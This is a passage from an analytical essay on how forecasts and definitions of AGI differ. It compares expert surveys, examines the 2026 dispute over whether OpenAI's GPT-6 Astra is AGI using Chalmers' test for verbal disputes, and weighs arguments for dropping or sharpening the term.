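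The AI Impacts results add another reason for caution, because respondents as a group did not follow the rule. In the 2023 survey, they put the chance of HLMI by 2036 near 30%, so they should have put the chance of full automation at least that high. When asked about full automation directly, they gave a chance that did not reach 10% until 2037. A funder who repeated Karnofsky's argument with this survey could therefore get a minimum of nearly 30% from one question and just under 10% from the other, and the rule does not determine which answer to believe.

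### A strict definition with a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more detailed definition when it surveyed its expert panel, LEAP, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
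- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Because the definition says "every", a system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only matched the average air traffic controller would not qualify. The definition has a fixed base year, like Karnofsky's condition about jobs, so people cannot raise the standard by getting better at their work. But a footnote to the same post summarises the definition as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires more skill but allows exceptions, so someone who saw only the footnote would be forecasting a somewhat different event.

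Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that this would happen, the experts' median estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people chosen for their success at earlier forecasts, also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

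It would be easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the middle date only among futures in which AGI arrives this century, and the median expert thought there was a 20% chance that it would not. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
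| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%. If the conditional chance rose steadily between 2050 and 2065, that would happen in about 2057, so the condition alone moves the date by about seven years. This is an approximation, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the experts' individual products.

The institute also had to correct how its report described three scenarios for AI in 2030, because it had presented the predicted shares of panelists as probabilities. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* welcomes the new wording, which says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario. That is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The AGI question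 avoids this problem by asking directly for the chance that more than half the panel will agree.

### The same forecasters on different events

The panel also answered questions about other events, so forecasts for different events can be compared within the same group of people. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. For superforecasters, the date was 2028.

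The same experts expect an AI that reliably does a day's programming about 20 years before AGI. The superforecasters' dates are 19 years apart. If someone loosely called both events "human-level AI", the two dates would look like a serious disagreement, even though the same panel gave both. The true gap is probably larger, because the condition about 2100 applies only to the AGI date.

The institute also asked a question closer to transformative AI, about how important AI would be in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, for a combined 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's.

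The experts' average answer of 35% is well above the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. Karnofsky had argued that AI could transform the world without being general, and these experts appear to agree with him. The comparison is imperfect because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Silver's scale also differs from Open Philanthropy's definition. Still, the answers are a reason not to use a date for strict AGI as a date for transformation.

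Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has separate questions on when "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive. Each question lists tests that a single system must pass. The second list is harder and includes assembling a model car. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. The harder tests therefore moved the median about four years later.

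The two groups of forecasters may overlap only partly, so some of the four-year gap could reflect who answered. Grace and colleagues quote earlier Metaculus medians of 2039 (as of 2023) and 2031 (as of 2025) but don't specify the question. If these are for the stronger system, the forecast moved eight years earlier in about two years and then slightly later. That eight-year change is much larger than either the gap between the definitions or the recent movement.

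The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether several kinds of AI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI did, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed, while 26.2% thought AI could already help create better versions of itself with little human involvement. The difference between 22.3% and 26.2% is only four people, so it means little. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is larger, and its direction is expected because superintelligence is defined as more capable than AGI.

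### The same event, different beliefs

When forecasters use the same definition, any remaining difference between their forecasts must come from what they expect to happen. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project use the same model to forecast the automated coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

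The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, while Lifland thought it took 4.5. If an automated coder needed a time horizon about a thousand times longer than the current one, that would be ten doublings, which at a steady pace would take 40 months by Kokotajlo's estimate and 45 by Lifland's. Five months is much less than the two years between their forecasts, so most of their disagreement must concern other things, such as how long a time horizon an automated coder needs or how much AI will speed up its own development.

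The same arithmetic helps explain why Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts earlier. They had previously estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, so ten doublings would have taken 55 months. They revised that estimate after METR updated its measurements and newer models continued the faster trend. On this simple calculation, the revision brought the automated coder 15 months closer for Kokotajlo and 10 months closer for Lifland, though the definition of the term stayed the same.

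New evidence doesn't always bring forecasters together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate about what AI would achieve in 2025, and the very slight advantage of those with later dates could be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test results and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because better results may or may not lead to wider effects. For example, Lifland's median for AGI was then around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is several decades away.

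For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to get better at coding and mathematics and gradually change from an assistant into an autonomous AI developer. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers that explosive growth would follow. Agreeing on a definition of an "autonomous AI developer" would not settle this disagreement, which is about what happens once one exists.

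Beliefs can also change within one group. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its question about AI's importance in 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The people, scale and target year were the same, so a change in definition probably didn't cause the rise.

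These forecasters may still be too cautious about the near future. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the progress experts expected for the year, with more than seven months left. Their date for AGI may still be right, because AGI in the institute's sense also requires skill in occupations unrelated to software.

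### Comparing one group with another

The cause of a difference between forecasts is much harder to identify when both the people and the question change. In the Cybernews poll, 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while the institute's experts put its arrival at 2050. The poll's looser definition probably accounts for part of the difference, since it doesn't require a system to beat professionals in every desk job. But the poll also had a small sample from a different population, and it asked people to choose a period instead of giving probabilities. The published results aren't enough to calculate how much each of these factors contributed to the gap of 20 or so years.

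The surveys by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute are more revealing, because the target that seems harder has the earlier date. HLMI, the AI Impacts target, is harder in most respects. It includes physical work, requires success at every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute allows them to be up to five times as expensive. The institute's definition is harder in that it sets the standard at the 90th percentile, requires a system that people can buy, and leaves the decision to a panel. These conditions might add a few years, but it would be surprising if they outweighed the requirement for robots that can do every kind of manual labour.

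HLMI should therefore have the later date, but AI Impacts' respondents put it at 2042, while the institute's experts put their AGI at 2050, or about 2057 if the forecast doesn't assume that it arrives this century. The instruction to assume no major disruption may have made the HLMI date somewhat earlier, and the wording effects in AI Impacts' surveys are large enough to produce a gap of this size in either direction. The two groups may also have different beliefs. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research, whereas the institute's panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders.

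The difference in strictness cannot explain the gap between the dates, because by itself it would put them in the opposite order. It may even have made the disagreement look smaller. If AI Impacts' respondents had answered the institute's easier question, and had been consistent, their date would probably have been earlier than 2042 and further from the panel's.

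## When a disagreement about AGI is only about words

In September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Unlike a disagreement about when AGI will arrive, this one could not be settled by waiting, because they were all talking about a system that already existed.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. All three could be right, depending on what they mean by AGI.

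### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He also describes a way to test whether a dispute is verbal.

His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man has gone round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

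Many words are harder to define than "going round", so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need definitions:

1. The parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original question the same way.
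3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If they can't, it was probably only about the word.

Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find, if they stop using the word "planet", that they agree about Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours. Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express what is in dispute, and suggests "good" as a possible example. "AGI" is not a plausible exception, because everyone who defines it does so in other words.

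Whether a dispute about AGI is verbal depends on who is arguing. If two engineers agree about everything a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, their dispute could be only about the word. Two investors arguing over the same question could have a factual dispute, because they disagree about what the system can do. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly factual. People can also agree only verbally, when they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

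To call a dispute merely verbal is to accuse the people in it of wasting their time. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that this accusation carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, where people choose their words with care. The burden is presumably lighter for posts on X, where people tend to word their claims less carefully.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman gave a longer version of his view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a claim about how other people use the word "AGI", and a poll can test it. In the Cybernews poll a month later, only 22.3% of AI researchers thought AGI existed, although the poll gave them a definition and Brockman had allowed that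 it might take the next model to cross the threshold.

Brockman also made a claim about ability. Developers used to write a separate connector for every program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs had no suitable interface to connect to. A model that works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard can, in principle, use any software a person can. This claim can be stated without the word "AGI", and a sceptic can dispute it directly, for example by asking how often Astra completes its tasks.

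Huang's post is harder to test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang did not mention his earlier standard, the creation of a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told her that Astra could theoretically build one, but that this remains hypothetical until someone sees it happen. Without the word "AGI", the post, as summarised in The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), contains little except credit for Astra and a promise of 400,000 more Nvidia chips. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

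Brockman and Huang may agree only in their wording. Brockman stressed the use of computers, while Huang's last stated standard was founding a company. A system could easily pass one test and fail the other.

Chalmers thinks disputes about words sometimes matter. One case is when a law, a contract or a promise contains the word. If Brockman had spoken a year earlier, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given both companies a financial reason to care whether Astra was AGI, but the amendments of April 2026 removed most of that reason. Words also matter when they carry strong associations. People argue over what counts as "torture" even when they agree about what happened, because the label changes how others see the act. "AGI" also carries strong associations, which may be why Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

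### Two scores for one model

Much of the argument about Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test on which it had scored both 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as a set of turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The scores differ mainly because of the "harness", the software that connects the model to the game.

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

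The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the special harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Two settings lower, it raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same benefit in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize and OpenAI agree about both numbers and how the tests produced them, so an argument about which is Astra's "real" score would be mostly about words. The standard score is better for comparing companies, while the higher one is better evidence of what customers get if their software uses the same features. A remaining factual question is whether those features would help as much on a task that lasts for months.

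With the special harness, Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median member of the public who finished the level. This is the harness result most relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Even so, it says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

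Counting actions also leaves out what the model learned before the game. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person yet learn and reason much better. By that standard, Astra's training counts against it, no matter how few moves it needs.

### Does Astra count?

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had proposed a different kind of test, made up of ten very different tasks. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Roytburg mentions three of the tasks: writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours.

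Roytburg presents the ten tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any adult could write the screenplay, so Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI is reasonable. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped to develop *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at a well-educated adult. The two positions are compatible if passing the ten tasks is sufficient to show generality but not necessary. Most people would fail the test and still be generally intelligent, so Astra could fail it and Brockman could still be right.

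The table applies the main definitions to Astra. "Not shown" means the published evidence doesn't settle the matter. The percentages for tests other than ARC-AGI-3 are OpenAI's own figures, as the AGI Society lists them.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | Relevant evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, as did models in 2023 | One model writes, programs, does mathematics and operates software | An agreed minimum range |
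| At least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks (Hinton) | Doubtful | 97.6% on very hard mathematics, 72.6% on a test of computer use | Comparisons with people on most other tasks |
| "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues | Not shown | Strong results in several fields | An agreed task list and scores for skilled adults |
| 100% across ten mental domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories | Results for Astra in all ten |
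| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Tests of learning in open-ended settings |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Doubtful | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Trials in real jobs across the economy |
| Nearly all valuable tasks at human cost (2023 essay contest) | Almost certainly not | Astra is software, and the standard includes physical work | Cheap robots with a similar range |
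| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not shown | Success at unfamiliar games bears on one task | Judged attempts at the others |
| Transformative AI, by actual effects (Karnofsky's definition #1) | Not so far | No change yet comparable to the industrial revolution | Time for effects to appear |
| Transformative AI, by potential effects (Cotra) | Not shown | Economists and AI researchers disagree about the likely effects | A reliable way to predict growth from tests |

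The loosest standard is the only one Astra clearly meets. Better tests could change the verdict on the doubtful cases, since a system can score low on a benchmark without doing worse than people. Astra had been public for only a few weeks, so an absence of large effects is weak evidence about its potential to transform the economy.

A result can also be credited to the wrong system. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but listing it in the table as something Astra did alone would be a mistake.

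### What remains once the word is gone

If they had to avoid the term "AGI", most of the people quoted about Astra could accept the evidence in the table. They might still disagree about how reliable Astra is, whether it can keep learning, and whether it can replace workers.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours", he told Roytburg. This is one anecdote about an older model, but it illustrates the difference between ability and reliability. If a system gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task without an error only 36% of the time. Brockman emphasised that Astra can fill out forms and use web pages at superhuman speed, but it could do so and still need someone to watch it. Someone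 could test whether it does by giving Astra a few hundred ordinary office tasks, leaving it alone, and counting how many it finished correctly.

The deepest disagreement is about learning. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Brockman offered some evidence of flexibility. Some of the instructions that OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote to show earlier models how to do things at the company now make Astra perform worse, apparently because it finds better methods without them.

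That testimony comes from a company with a commercial interest, but it is at least about real work. It doesn't show that Astra improves with experience. A new employee who needs little training may still learn a great deal during the first year. To test whether Astra does too, an employer could give it an unfamiliar job for three months and compare its work in the first week with its work in the last.

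The evidence about replacing workers is especially easy to misread. Brockman said that human oversight and accountability should last forever, and that software engineers are becoming managers of AI systems. A firm that follows his advice would keep its staff even if Astra could do everything they do. Employment figures would then understate what Astra can do, but they could also overstate it if managers dismissed people because they believed an exaggerated claim. A trial comparing similar teams with and without human members would be better evidence than employment figures.

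Researchers can run these trials without defining AGI. Brockman and Marcus might predict the same results, in which case their dispute would be almost entirely about words. Their published remarks are too general for us to tell whether their predictions would differ.

### AGI since 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

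Agüera y Arcas explained the reasoning to Musser. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and level of ability as separate, so he counts the first large language models as general although they were barely articulate. Developers train such a model on one task, predicting the next word, but doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, by contrast, brain damage can take away language and leave the ability to play chess or do mathematics.

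For arguments like this one, Chalmers has a version of his test that replaces the contested word with two numbered words, one for each side's definition. Let AGI-1 be a system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, and AGI-2 one that is at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Agüera y Arcas can say that AGI-1 existed by 2023 and AGI-2 did not. Someone who uses Hinton's definition, AGI-2, can say the same, so the question of whether AGI existed in 2023 was largely verbal.

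Whether language leads to broad competence is a factual question. If it does, developers should be able to close most of the remaining gaps by improving language models and connecting them to other software. Bach's objection about efficient learning suggests that they may need a different kind of system. Future models will provide evidence for one view or the other, whatever people call them.

### Does loose use distort the debate?

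A verbal dispute may waste time without doing any further harm. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a more serious accusation. In 2026 she wrote that the gaps between meanings of AGI were starting to damage people's ability to think together about the transition to extremely advanced AI. Her charge, spelled out a little further, depends on four claims:

1. People who say "AGI" mean different things by it.
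2. Those meanings now pick out different systems.
3. Listeners take conclusions that hold for one meaning and apply them to another.
4. They make worse decisions as a result.

There is good evidence that definitions of AGI differ. Toner lists six, including two from OpenAI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sort definitions into a taxonomy and find that they reflect incompatible values as well as different assumptions. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave Information Age the example of OpenAI's charter, which she said makes economic worth the threshold for intelligence and so ranks productivity above things like care and ethical judgement.

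Written definitions are weaker evidence of what people mean in conversation. Someone who says "AGI" at a dinner may have no definition in mind. Toner's favourite definition, from Joe Carlsmith, includes the phrase "you know, the big AI thing". The informal surveys at NeurIPS covered only what the letters stood for.

Because AI capabilities are uneven, AI is unlikely to meet all these definitions around the same time. Toner points to serious people who said that AGI existed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. The table supports her, since models from 2023 already meet one definition and Astra almost certainly doesn't meet another. It gives less support for a gap among the demanding cognitive definitions, because there is too little evidence to say whether Astra meets some of them but not others.

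Listeners plausibly carry conclusions from one meaning of AGI to another, and the mistake could go in either direction. A person who hears that AGI has arrived might expect mass unemployment within a year, although that conclusion assumes a system that can do nearly every job. Todd worries about the opposite mistake, that people told today's AI is AGI may ask why the world isn't stranger and stop listening to warnings about more capable systems. He thinks an AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the workforce, or even a new species, than a tool.

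In a few cases, people have lost track of what a label or number refers to. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. The site had also reported human parity on the same basis. The review that attached the wrong definition to a survey's forecast of high-level machine intelligence made a similar mistake.

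These are errors by writers, and they don't show what readers came to believe. To find that out, researchers could describe the same system to two groups, call it AGI for only one of them, and ask both how it will affect jobs and safety over the next five years. If the answers matched, the label would be doing little harm.

The claim that decisions got worse is the hardest part of the charge to support. Financial markets offer a partial test, because Huang posted during a holiday weekend and trading resumed on the Tuesday. Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Luria explains these changes without relying on the word "AGI". He says investors were responding to Astra itself, which put OpenAI back in the lead and so helped the companies most dependent on it.

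Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, or rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so faster expected growth should push rates up. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, which would put them near 10% in the world that some AI executives describe. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to spending on data centres, but Astra added little. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government debt fell slightly, on average, around major model releases.

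So investors as a group didn't treat the announcement as news of an economic transformation. This counts against the idea that a loose claim of AGI easily misleads people with money at stake. It doesn't show whether such claims mislead voters, students choosing careers or officials writing laws. Loose use of the term could also do harm by muting people's response. Huang had already declared AGI twice, by Roytburg's count, and people who learn to ignore such claims may also ignore a correct one.

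The best-documented harm comes from the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the companies amended until almost nothing in it depended on the word "AGI". That harm fell mostly on the two companies, which could afford lawyers and eventually fixed the problem. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that a continued focus on imminent AGI could muddle people's understanding of present technology and obscure its current effects on society. He may be right, but nobody has measured how much attention the word diverts.

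### Dropping the term

Toner thinks people should stop using "AGI" for most purposes. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single central meaning. This vagueness was harmless in the early 2000s, when "AGI" clearly enough meant something much broader than the narrow AI of the time. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others, so the term no longer identifies anything specific. She dates the change to ChatGPT in late 2022.

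In her experience people use the term for two purposes. Some want to predict a sharp change in how the world works. She advises them to name the development that would cause it, such as:

- fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve very quickly
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore do without them
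- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason

Others only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. They can say that directly, or use the term "superintelligence", which Toner considers equally fuzzy but still distant enough to be useful. One of her readers doubts this will last, because people are already stretching that word too.

Her list suits the debate about existential risk because different items call for different precautions. A government could watch for automated research by auditing a few companies, whereas self-sufficient AI would require mines, factories and power stations, which are hard to hide. Toner also suggests describing outcomes vividly, an idea she takes from Cotra, who complains that phrases like "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over. One example is a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. She prefers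 energy to economic statistics because some people who have thought hard about the subject expect transformations that those statistics might miss.

### Defending the term

Irving defends the term "AGI" against Toner, arguing that it naturally becomes vaguer as AGI gets closer and that the idea of generality helped people predict progress.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post from January 2025, made a similar argument about vagueness by comparing AGI to a travel destination. "Let's go to New York" is a clear proposal to people in another city but means nothing to people already in Times Square. The post concludes that widespread disagreement about whether AGI exists shows that it is close. A commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming of Christ will look like, so by this reasoning it must be near too.

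The commenter is right that disagreement alone proves little. Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence in 2007, when no machine was close to satisfying the ambitious ones. The post could make a better argument from the fact that informed people have started to disagree about particular systems. This is evidence that AI has reached the looser definitions, but not that it is close to the stricter ones.

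There is a better case that the concept of generality has been useful. Anyone who expected progress to come from separate programs for translation, coding and mathematics would have been surprised when one kind of model learned to do all three. The concept can still be used to make predictions. For example, Brockman's account of computer use implies that Astra's successors will handle unfamiliar software without a new connector for each program, and customers can check whether they do.

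But "generality" was a poor guide to how uneven the abilities would be. It would not have led anyone to expect a model that solves research-level mathematics but needs help with a playlist. Toner can also accept Irving's point about the past, since she says the term was once helpful. They disagree about whether it still helps people predict anything that more specific terms would not.

### Sharpening it

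One compromise is to keep the term "AGI" but divide it into levels. Under the levels Morris and colleagues proposed, someone can call a system "Emerging AGI" and deny that it is "Competent AGI", so the question of whether it is AGI no longer needs a single yes or no. Forrester's title similarly says that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent".

Sharper definitions also have drawbacks. Walsh expects there will never be a single test of AGI, because "general" covers too much. He says ARC-AGI-3 measures only adaptability and the ability to reason about new problems. Johnson goes further and denies that anyone can judge whether Astra is AGI, since no definition is stable enough. She objects that OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. A commenter on Todd's essay adds that a mathematician with good software is far more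 capable than the same person with a pencil, so even "human level" depends on an arbitrary choice of tools.

Each group that fixes these choices adds another definition, and people can still switch between definitions. Marcus has put his name to two, a score out of 100% and a list of ten tasks. He can defend both, but anyone who quotes him on AGI has to find out which he means. A precise definition works best when people have agreed in advance to be bound by it, as in a forecasting question or a bet.

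Todd would rather replace "AGI" with a list of abilities, but he admits that a list is much less catchy. He considers several shorter substitutes. "Human-level AI", a suggestion he credits to Toner, is at least obviously vague, but it fits badly if AI's abilities remain uneven while it transforms the world. "Drop-in remote worker", used by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is easy to picture but leaves out systems that could be dangerous without being able to do a remote worker's job. "Transformative AI" focuses on what Todd thinks matters most but doesn't indicate which systems would qualify.

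Even Altman, according to Information Age, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Its critics are unlikely to get rid of the term soon, because newspapers, companies and most of the public will go on searching for it. Toner doesn't expect it to vanish overnight either, and she thinks its vagueness is useful in slang such as "AGI-pilled", which describes someone convinced that AI will be an enormous deal very soon. Todd advises at least checking the definition whenever someone uses the word. Speakers can save listeners the trouble by defining it in a sentence. If Brockman had said which office tasks Astra could finish unsupervised, and how often, Walsh could have said whether he disagreed.
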